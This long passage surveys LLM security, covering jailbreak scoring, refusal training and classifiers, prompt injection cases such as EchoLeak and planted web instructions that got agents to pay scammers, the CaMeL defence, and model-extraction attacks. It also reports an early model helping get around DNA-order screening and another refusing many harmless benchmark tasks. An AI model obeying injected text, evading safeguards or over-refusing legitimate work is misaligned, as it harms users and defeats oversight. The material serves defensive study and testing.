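Suppose a tester makes 200 attempts and the model refuses 120. Of the other 80 answers, 30 are off topic, 30 are too vague or wrong to help, and 20 would be useful to a criminal. Counting every answer that isn't a refusal gives an attack success rate of 40 per cent, while counting only the useful answers gives 10 per cent. The difference tends to be largest for heavily disguised requests, because a request garbled enough to get past the safety training may also be too garbled for the model to answer well.

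Franco's results show the same problem on a large scale. The program that steered PAIR flagged about half of its 4,346 attempts against Opus 4.8 as successes. The panel, which required four of the five judges to agree, confirmed only 15.5 per cent of those. Across 6,840 flagged attempts, one judge, GPT-6 Astra Pro, rated 66.5 per cent of the answers harmful, while another, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated only 20.0 per cent harmful. Two studies with different judges could therefore report success rates that differ threefold for the same answers.

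The tester should write the scoring rules before the test, use the same judges for every model, and keep each judge's verdict so that others can apply a different rule. In subjects such as chemistry, an expert should check a sample of the answers, because an answer can sound dangerous and still be wrong.

A shared standard would also help settle public disputes about jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions work with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks.

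### Training the model to refuse

The first defence is more and better refusal training. OpenAI uses attacker models to generate jailbreaks and trains the target model to resist them, much as in adversarial training of a classifier. To check that this resistance extends beyond one attacker's jailbreaks, OpenAI takes half the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacker that produced no training data.

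GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks in OpenAI's fixed tests came from models that had learned to beat earlier versions, so older models were bound to do badly on them. Those tests also left out the classifiers that OpenAI runs alongside the model, so they measured only one layer of the defence.

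Refusal training adds no computation per request, but it can make a model refuse legitimate questions that resemble harmful ones. Testers should therefore include harmless questions on sensitive subjects in every run. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones.

### Adding classifiers before and after the model

A provider can also put separate classifiers around the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers at Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content, and used it to generate many training examples for the classifiers. When the rules change, the team can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

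One classifier reads the user's input, and another reads the model's output as it appears and can stop the answer partway through. The output classifier makes different kinds of attack less successful, including strings added to the prompt and many-shot jailbreaking, because a harmful answer may look much the same whatever prompt produced it. The input classifier looks for attempts to get around the output classifier, such as a request to write the answer in code.

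Red-teamers, people invited by a developer to attack its system, spent over 3,000 hours on an early version. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that drew detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. However, that version blocked too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later version, which was not the one tested in those 3,000 hours, increased refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent.

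*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor system whose "exchange classifier" reads the output together with the conversation, because an answer that replaces dangerous terms with agreed code words can look harmless on its own. A first classifier, which needs little computing, checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second that needs much more. If the first uses 1 unit of computing per exchange, the second uses 50, and 2 per cent of exchanges need both, the average is 2 units, compared with 50 if the second checked everything. The system also uses probes, small classifiers that add very little computing because they read values the model already calculates as it works.

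The successor refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic and used a fortieth of the computing power needed to run the exchange classifier on everything. That is about 500 refusals per million requests, compared with 3,800 extra refusals for the older system. Both figures are close to a false positive rate, since nearly all ordinary traffic is legitimate.

Broader filters inconvenience users more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. This is not a false positive rate, because a session can contain many requests and some of the triggers were correct. When the safeguards trigger, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, which is less annoying than a refusal.

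paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points to a more direct measure of the cost. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic's own comparison shows Fable scoring 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark, because cybersecurity safeguards triggered on tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the weaker fallback model. A tester should therefore attack the fallback as well, and check how much its answers would help.

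OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of its earlier models. Readers also need the false positive rate to tell whether the new safeguards are better at identifying harmful activity or just stricter.

### Acting on the account

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can miss an attacker who makes many attempts or splits a project across conversations. The provider can see both patterns in the account's history. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk and lets its monitoring systems consider more of those users' activity. Ordinary users are unaffected if the assessment is right, but a wrongly flagged security researcher may face repeated refusals. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards as a whole could slow or stop legitimate work, including some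 unrelated to cybersecurity.

Providers can also loosen the rules for customers they have verified. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. This lets the provider keep strict filters for the public without blocking defenders, but it gives attackers more reason to steal a verified account.

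### Results from late 2026

OpenAI reported in its November system card that jailbreak resistance fell in both of its new models, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse.

The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the research organisation SecureBio, describes a related problem in a test where an agent tries to get around the safety screening of DNA orders. With the biology classifiers off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 per cent of requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then helped anyway. A scorer might count that as safe, but the user could apply the same method to the dangerous sequence. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

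Versions with the full production safeguards refused every request throughout, so the classifiers would have blocked the requests that the model failed to refuse. SecureBio still wants both the classifiers and the model's own refusals, because a jailbreak may get past the classifiers and providers may switch them off for trusted customers. Only a test with the classifiers off could have revealed the problem, and a tester who also wants to know how the system responds to ordinary customers needs a second run with them on.

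Anthropic's recent results mainly concern the most serious attacks. In July, after a jailbreak of Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls, the company added a classifier that blocked that technique in over 99 per cent of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The figure covers one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one. In its September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak and fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

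Franco's two full-scale tests, TAP and PAP, together succeeded in 8.19 per cent of attempts against the same model. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding, because Franco counted any answer the judges found harmful, in categories from misinformation to malware, while Anthropic reported on the gravest failures. A company that plans to offer Fable 5.1 to the public should consider both findings.

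## Protecting applications that read untrusted text

An email assistant can be attacked even when its users are honest, because it reads messages that anyone can send them. Refusal training gives limited protection against this kind of attack, called prompt injection. It teaches a model to refuse requests that are harmful no matter who makes them, but an injected request is often something the model routinely does for its user, such as forwarding a message.

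### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a command, the visitor can type SQL that the database will run. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as a value even if it contains SQL.

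In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argues that language models don't separate instructions from data the way databases separate commands from values. A model only predicts the next token, and it receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's email as one sequence. Developers add special tokens to show where each part begins and train the model to give some parts more weight. But those tokens are just more input to the calculation, so they make the model less likely to obey instructions in the email but can't guarantee that it won't.

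A model that ignored all instructions in documents wouldn't be much use. A programmer who asks an agent to install software by following the manual wants it to obey instructions that a stranger wrote. But in David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve the application. The model should use the CV only as evidence for the score, so it should not obey that sentence.

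### From an email to a tool call

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks by someone who never prompts the model directly. They built a mock assistant on GPT-4 that could search the web, read and send email, look up contacts and store notes. All its tools returned prepared content, so the attacks affected no real system.

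To attack an assistant like this, a stranger might send an email that contains a request to the assistant among ordinary text. When the user later asks for a summary of new mail, the program puts the operator's instructions, a description of the tools, the user's question and the new emails into one sequence. The model then writes a tool call (structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs) to search the mailbox for contracts. The program runs the search and adds the results to the sequence. The model writes a second call to email the results to the stranger, and then gives the user the summary.

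The program checked that each call had the right format and that the user was allowed to search and send mail, and both checks passed. Security specialists call such a program a "confused deputy" because it has privileges the attacker lacks and uses them on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what the deputy can do.

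In one of Greshake and colleagues' demonstrations, the mock assistant read a malicious email and forwarded it to everyone in the address book, so the injection could spread like a computer worm. In another, the model saved part of the injection in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked about the last conversation. It then read the notes, and the attacker regained control.

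They also tested a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, by putting invisible instructions in web pages on their own computer. The instructions told it to find out the user's name, without saying how. Bing Chat made small talk with a user posing as a journalist, got the name, and offered a link that would have sent it to the attacker. The product ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, but not when the same text came from a web page.

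Greshake and colleagues chose these examples to show what was possible and did not measure success rates. Their injections into GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, worked much less well inside larger programs.

### Researchers' demonstrations against products

The best-known case since then is EchoLeak, which the security group Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's mail and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that an outsider could steal some of that material by sending one email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. The attack worked when they later asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email.

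The attack got past three protections and took advantage of one ordinary feature of the chat window:

- Microsoft's injection classifier passed the email because it read like an ordinary business request to a person.
- A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed a less common way of writing them.
- The chat window loaded images automatically, so the web address of an image could carry data out without a click.
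- A rule limited which sites could supply images, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from elsewhere.

Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a real victim.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists data-theft attacks that researchers had reported against more than a dozen products since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack. These reports make it hard to accept Reddy and Gujral's description of earlier prompt injections as largely theoretical. Vendors fixed nearly all of the reported vulnerabilities quickly, usually by blocking the route by which the data left. The models could still follow injected instructions, so a new attack only needed a different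 route.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days in July 2026. One attack used poisoned memory. Another used a flaw that the company Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Claude's extension never checked that a person had made the click that starts one of its nine built-in tasks, so any other extension in the same browser could forge the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar.

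This was an ordinary software bug, not a prompt injection, since no text misled the model. Testers who only plant text in documents would miss it. In September, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reported a similar attack, in which researchers used a single extension to hijack AI features in five products and reached files and sensors in some demonstrations. The victim has to install the extension first, which makes such attacks harder to carry out than sending an email.

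Poisoned memory is a longer-lasting version of Greshake and colleagues' attack on stored notes. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an August 2026 threat model by the security group Forcepoint X-Labs, in which an agent saves hidden text from a web page as a "fact" in its memory and relies on it weeks later during an unrelated task. A tester who starts every test with a clean memory will miss this attack.

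That same month, Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa showed that the chatbot Grok could leak a user's chats and other personal information when asked to summarise a web page. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) explains that the page contained encrypted instructions, which Grok decrypted and followed. Unlike invisible characters, which hide text from people, encryption hides it from filters, which inspect the page without decrypting it. Grok's developer had known about the attack since June, but it still worked when the story appeared on 20 August. A similar attack that week got Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak a password.

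### Instructions planted on real web pages

Criminals have also started planting instructions for AI agents in web pages. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found two such campaigns on the open web in July 2026. In both, the attackers pushed their sites up the search rankings and hid instructions off the edge of the screen or in data meant for machines.

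One site posed as software documentation. Its hidden text told coding agents they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error and explained how to pay in cryptocurrency. The other imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, and instructed agents to treat it as the genuine site.

In a laboratory test, Zscaler sent its own agent to the sites, running it on 26 models in turn. Four of the models made the payment. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted the fake DeBank as legitimate, but only when they had no trusted reference for the real one. The campaigns were real, but Mascellino reports no agent outside the laboratory that paid. No single vendor can fix such pages, so protection depends on how each agent's owner has set it up, for example whether it can spend money without asking.

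### Willison's three conditions

According to Willison, an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send data out. A designer can check for all three conditions before writing any code, and removing any one of them stops this kind of theft.

An ordinary email assistant meets all three conditions because it can search the mailbox, strangers can write to it, and it can send mail. The table shows the drawbacks of removing each condition.

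| Condition removed | How | What the user loses | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | The assistant sees only the message being read, with no mailbox search, files or contacts | Answers that draw on earlier mail, such as what a client agreed to in March | Anything confidential in that message |
| Untrusted content | It reads only mail from colleagues | Help with mail from customers and suppliers, which may be most of the work | Data requested in outsiders' text that a colleague forwards or quotes |
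| A way to send data out | It writes drafts but can't send them, and the app removes links and outside images from its answers | Automatic replies and clickable links | Private data in a draft that the user sends without reading |

Developers can easily overlook a channel through which an application can leak data. Copilot couldn't send email, but the EchoLeak attack leaked data through an image. Letting the assistant reply only to people already in a conversation doesn't prevent leaks, because the attacker is one of them.

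A less drastic option is to reduce a model's privileges, whenever it processes text from someone, to those that person would have. David C takes this rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The assistant could then summarise a stranger's email without any tools, and search the mailbox in a separate session that contains none of the stranger's words. It couldn't find "the contract this customer mentions" on its own, because the customer's text would have to enter the session with the tools. The summary would have to stay out of that session too, because it might repeat the injected instruction.

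The three conditions cover only data theft. The fake licence scam needed no private data, only a hidden instruction and an agent that could spend money. An injection could also delete mail or falsify a summary without sending any data out. For each tool, a designer should ask what would happen if a stranger could use it directly.

### Marking, filtering and asking the user

Marking untrusted text is the easiest defence to add. The program puts labels around the email, or encodes it recognisably, and tells the model that nothing inside is an instruction. A related technique is to repeat the user's request after the untrusted text. David C says Microsoft has found that marking makes injection harder and that even simple tags can help. Marking takes almost no computing and blocks no legitimate mail, but it works only if the model ignores instructions in the marked text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill,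 Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that marking and repetition were both much less secure than the CaMeL design described below when tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted injections.

A detection filter reads the untrusted text before the model does and blocks it, or removes the parts that look like instructions. Vendors often claim that their filters catch 95 per cent of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in web security. If an attacker sends 20 different versions and the filter has a 95 per cent chance of catching each, the chance that at least one gets through is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). This assumes that the versions succeed or fail independently, but a real attacker would also learn from the failures.

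Business email is full of instructions. "Please send the signed contract to our lawyers" might be a genuine request or an injection. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier by sounding like a genuine request, and a filter strict enough to stop it would probably block a lot of legitimate email too. Some newer filters also read the user's request, so that they can remove instructions unrelated to the task and keep the rest.

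Asking the user to confirm each risky action works only if the user checks each one, and someone who has approved 200 harmless actions may not look closely at the next. The interruptions also make an agent much less useful. Still, confirmation can help. Manifold rated the Claude for Chrome flaw as high severity by default but critical once a user had turned on "Act without asking", because the assistant then read the victim's mail silently.

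The request for confirmation has to show what will happen, including the recipient and the full content. Confirmation also has to cover every route by which data can leave. In EchoLeak, the data left when the chat window loaded an image, which designers would not think to ask permission for. A team that relies on confirmation can test how well it works by inserting harmless but plainly wrong actions into normal use, with the users' prior agreement, and counting how many they approve.

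### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to rank its sources of instruction, typically with the operator first, the user next, and emails, web pages and tool results last. The training examples contain conflicts between these sources, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranked source. Like refusal training, this adds no computation when the model runs.

For some of the most recent measurements, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo so that one agent receives the user's request and delegates parts of it to specialists, such as an email agent and a calendar agent. Each model faced 949 injected tasks in each set-up, and 97 harmless tasks without injections. The first two columns of figures show how the models did with no outside protection.

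| Model | Harmless tasks completed, no CaMeL | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL on each agent | Attack success, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

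The drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5 is large, and GPT-5.5 also completed more of the harmless tasks. Better training is the most likely explanation, although the experiment didn't isolate it. Flash Lite's low figure is less impressive because it completed barely a quarter of its users' tasks and may simply be unable to complete the attacker's.

Fable 5's resistance seems to have made it less useful. It refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. That figure presumably counts every task it refused in at least one set-up, since it completed 69.1 per cent of the tasks without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it recognised the benchmark as a test of prompt injection and became overcautious. If so, it might refuse less in an ordinary office, but attacks might also succeed more often there.

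### CaMeL: deciding the steps before reading the text

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on an earlier idea of Willison's and divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never the untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. This design doesn't depend on either model resisting an injection.

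Suppose the user asks the application to send Julie a summary of the meeting notes. The privileged model writes a short program with three steps: fetch the notes, have the quarantined model summarise them, and send the result to Julie. A separate interpreter then runs the program. If the notes contain an instruction to email a stranger, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send anything. The injection can't add a fourth step, because the program was complete before the interpreter fetched the notes.

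An attacker who can edit the notes can still corrupt the summary, so Julie may receive something false. If the user asked to send the summary to "whoever the notes say is responsible", the attacker can also choose the recipient. CaMeL deals with this by recording where each value came from and checking a policy before each tool call. A policy could forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't authorised to read it. Somebody has to write those policies, and Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any.

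The design also makes the agent less capable. The privileged model must write its program without seeing what the tools will return, so it needs an exact description of each tool's output in advance. It can't read an email and then choose an action it hadn't planned for. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, putting CaMeL on every agent cut task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points.

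Even when each agent is protected separately, an attack can still pass between them in their messages. Peters-Gill and colleagues also planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a team of three agents to send someone a summary of some applicants' details over Slack. The first two agents handled the database text safely as data. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its message to the third agent, which sent notifications. That agent treats messages from the coordinator as its user's instructions, so its privileged model read the planted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

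They also prove that if agents can include tool results in their instructions to one another, and at least one tool returns untrusted text, that text can change what the team does on at least one request. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into trusted instructions and data that the receiving agent's privileged model can't see. The interpreter rejects any message whose instructions depend on a tool's output. This stopped every attack in the benchmark and lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

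### Testing an application that reads untrusted text

A tester can start by listing every source of text that reaches the model, including file names, calendar invitations, tool results, stored memories and messages from other agents. They then plant a harmless instruction in each, such as a request to send a made-up code to an address they control, and give the application ordinary tasks. An attack succeeds if the application makes the forbidden tool call or network request. A mention of the planted instruction in the model's summary isn't enough to show that the model obeyed it, because the model may be warning the user.

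The tester should run the same tasks with and without injections and record how many the application completes in each case. Otherwise, a defence that stops every attack by refusing to read outside mail would look perfect. The attacks should also be adaptive. If the application has an injection filter, some of the planted text should be written to get past it, and some tests should bypass the filter altogether to show what happens when it fails.

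Failed tool calls are worth monitoring once the service is running. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so a run of rejected calls may be the first sign of an attack.

### Can training solve the problem?

David C wrote for the NCSC in 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was. He described marking, training and detection as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model doesn't have. The article recommends fixed rules outside the model that limit what the system can do. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the article suggests that an LLM may be unsuitable.

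Official guidance in 2026 gave the same advice. In May, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with the NCSC and other agencies, told organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access. On 20 August, the NCSC issued interim advice, summarised in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026). The NCSC warned against relying solely on safeguards built into a model and recommended running higher-risk agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with access only to what the task requires.

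The AI laboratories don't claim that training is enough either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, acknowledges in an issue brief that developers still have work to do on prompt injection. It recommends sandboxes, minimal access and monitoring to companies that deploy agents.

The best argument for training is the table of results above. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so CaMeL would have given it no extra security on this benchmark, and on AssetOpsBench CaMeL made the strongest models noticeably less useful. Training also protects agents that must read something before deciding what to do, which CaMeL can't easily support. If newer models keep improving, customers might reasonably doubt that they need CaMeL.

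But the attacks in that benchmark were fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the zero success rate as immunity, and cite large-scale tests in which adaptive attackers succeeded at least sometimes against every leading model they tried. Even for the benchmark's own attacks, zero successes in 949 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4 per cent, or one in 250. That rate might be enough for an attacker who can send thousands of emails for almost nothing.

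The disagreement is therefore partly about how much harm a successful attack can do. For an assistant that summarises public web pages and has no other tools, a well-trained model may be enough if untrusted text is marked, because the worst result is a bad summary. If an agent can read a company's files and write to outsiders, one successful attack could do serious harm, and a lower success rate only delays it. Such an agent needs limits that hold even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. Its designers can still use the best-trained model available within those limits.

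## Limiting what prediction outputs reveal about the model

Unlike the attacks described so far, which aim for a wrong or forbidden output, model extraction uses the model's normal outputs to work out its parameters or to train a copy that behaves like it. The copy's parameters may be completely different from the original's. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) also counts the recovery of training text as extraction, but that needs different tests, which a later section covers.

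A copy's accuracy is the share of inputs it labels correctly, and its agreement (or fidelity) is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. Suppose there are two possible labels, the original and the copy each mislabel ten texts in a hundred, and no text is mislabelled by both. Both models are 90 per cent accurate, but they agree on only 80 texts. A rival developer mainly wants accuracy, while a spammer wants agreement, because the spammer is looking for the original's mistakes.

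### Solving for the parameters

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), attacked two services, run by Amazon and BigML, that trained models on customers' data and answered queries to those models. The researchers copied models they had trained in their own accounts, and each copy agreed with its target on every input they tested.

| Service | Type of model | Training data | Queries | Time |
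|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adult (income) | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey on steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, the first two attacks cost 7 and 15 cents.

A logistic regression works like the simple sentiment classifier from the earlier sections, but its inputs can be any numerical features, and it also adds a constant called the bias. An attacker who sees the probability *p* can recover the weighted sum by calculating the log-odds. With two features,

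ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

The attacker chose *x*₁ and *x*₂ and the API returned *p*, so the only unknowns are the two weights and the bias, and three queries give three equations for them.

| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Confidence score | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | *b* = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | *w*₁ + *b* = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | *w*₂ + *b* = −2 |

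The bias is −1 and the weights are 2 and −1. The attacker can now calculate the model's output for any input without paying for another query. At (1, 1), for example, the log-odds are 0 and the confidence score is 0.5.

Stealing a model with *d* features takes *d* + 1 queries. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 on average for their two-class models. The number doesn't depend on how much data the model was trained on.

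The same attack would work on the sentiment classifier. For the single word "superb", it returns 0.881. The log-odds of that score is 2.0, which is the word's weight. At Amazon's 2016 price, learning the weights of 10,000 words this way would cost $1. The attacker could then look for damaging synonyms offline, so the provider would not see the repeated queries that an attack like TextFooler normally sends. Tramèr and colleagues did not test models that take text, but expected them to be easy to reverse-engineer.

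Other models take more work. A neural network's equations are nonlinear, so the attacker has to search for a solution and needs more queries than there are parameters. A small network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries to reach 99.96 per cent agreement. A decision tree has no weights to solve for, but each of its end points tends to have its own confidence score, so an attacker can find where the tree branches by changing one feature at a time and watching for the score to change.

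### The last layer of commercial language models

Nobody has published a way to solve for all the parameters of a large commercial LLM. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered only the last layer.

This layer turns an internal list of numbers, the hidden state **g**, into one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

**z** = **W** **g**

The length of **g** is the model's hidden width. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, the width is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so **W** is a table with 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Every list of logits is a weighted sum of those columns, so its 32,000 entries can vary in only 4,096 independent ways.

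A made-up model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens shows how logits reveal a model's width. Suppose three prompts produce the logits (1, 1, 3, 0), (2, 1, 5, 1) and (1, 3, 5, −2). The third list is five times the first minus twice the second, and any further list would also be a combination of the first two. The number of independent lists, called the rank, stays at 2 no matter how many more prompts the attacker sends. The rank cannot exceed the width, and with enough varied prompts it almost always equals the width.

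Real outputs contain small rounding errors, so the researchers looked for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction. On an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047.

The same calculation recovers **W**, but only up to an unknown mixing of its columns. Mixing the columns and making the opposite change to the hidden states leaves every logit the same, so the outputs can't show which version the model uses.

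Commercial APIs did not return full lists of logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the top five tokens, and its logit bias setting let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers used this setting to bring other tokens into the top five, then subtracted the known boost to rebuild the whole list a few tokens at a time.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
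|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same leak independently. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000 in queries. They also noted that customers can use the same mathematics to detect certain changes to a model or to identify which model produced an output.

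Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. In 2023, OpenAI had already removed an option that would have made the attack cheaper by returning log-probabilities for the prompt as well as the answer.

The stolen layer is a small part of the model. In LLaMA 7B, it would contain about 131 million of the 7 billion parameters, or 2 per cent. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows that outputs can also reveal a narrow layer beneath the last one. This exposes another detail of the design but falls far short of recovering a working model.

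### Copying a classifier or a translator

Copying a model's behaviour scales much better. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) trained BERT models for several tasks and treated them as hosted services. They sent each model either random words or text from Wikipedia, and trained a second BERT model on its answers. They estimated the cost from Google's prices.

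| Task | Queries | Cost | Accuracy of original | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia | Copy from Wikipedia, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Natural language inference | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 77.1% |
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Failed | 66.8% | 66.0% |

The sentiment copy was still 89.6 per cent accurate with a tenth of the queries, which would cost about $6. The yes/no copy is much less impressive, since always giving the more common answer would score 62.1 per cent. It reached 72.7 per cent with 50 times as many queries, at a cost of $516.

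Nonsense queries work because the attacker starts with BERT, which has already learned a lot about language from its public training and only has to learn the task. In a question-answering test using Wikipedia text, a copy that started from BERT reached an F1 score of 86.1 per cent, while a different network without that public training reached at most 58.9 per cent. The BERT copy was still not equivalent to the original, as their answers to new questions made from Wikipedia text overlapped by only 59.2 per cent.

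Translation services return text without confidence scores, but they are just as easy to copy. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) sent about 4.5 million English sentences to each of Google, Bing and Systran and trained models on the German translations. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations from 0 to 100, Bing scored 32.9 on news text and its copy scored 32.4. All the copies came within 0.6 points of the originals. The data would have cost $12,803 through Google's API or $6,000 through Bing's, but the researchers estimated that someone could collect it from a free demo page for about $10 in computing.

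The researchers then used the copies as white-box stand-ins for the originals. They used gradients to find small changes that made a copy translate a word as its opposite, and between 12 and 23 per cent of the changes that fooled a copy also worked on the real service. The heat example in the first section, where "102F" became "22C", comes from this study. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021) describes the same two steps for BERT classifiers of sentiment and topic.

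### The Proofpoint email filter

A copied model also helped researchers get past a commercial spam filter. Proofpoint, an email security company, added spam scores to the headers of messages it processed. If a message went to an address that didn't exist, the customer's mail server could bounce it back to the sender with the score included. A sender who received these bounces got a score for each attempt, while the spammer in the first section's threat model learned at most whether a message arrived.

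According to MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, attackers could use these scores to build a copy of the classifier and learn to write emails it would score favourably. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the researchers did this and evaded the live system.

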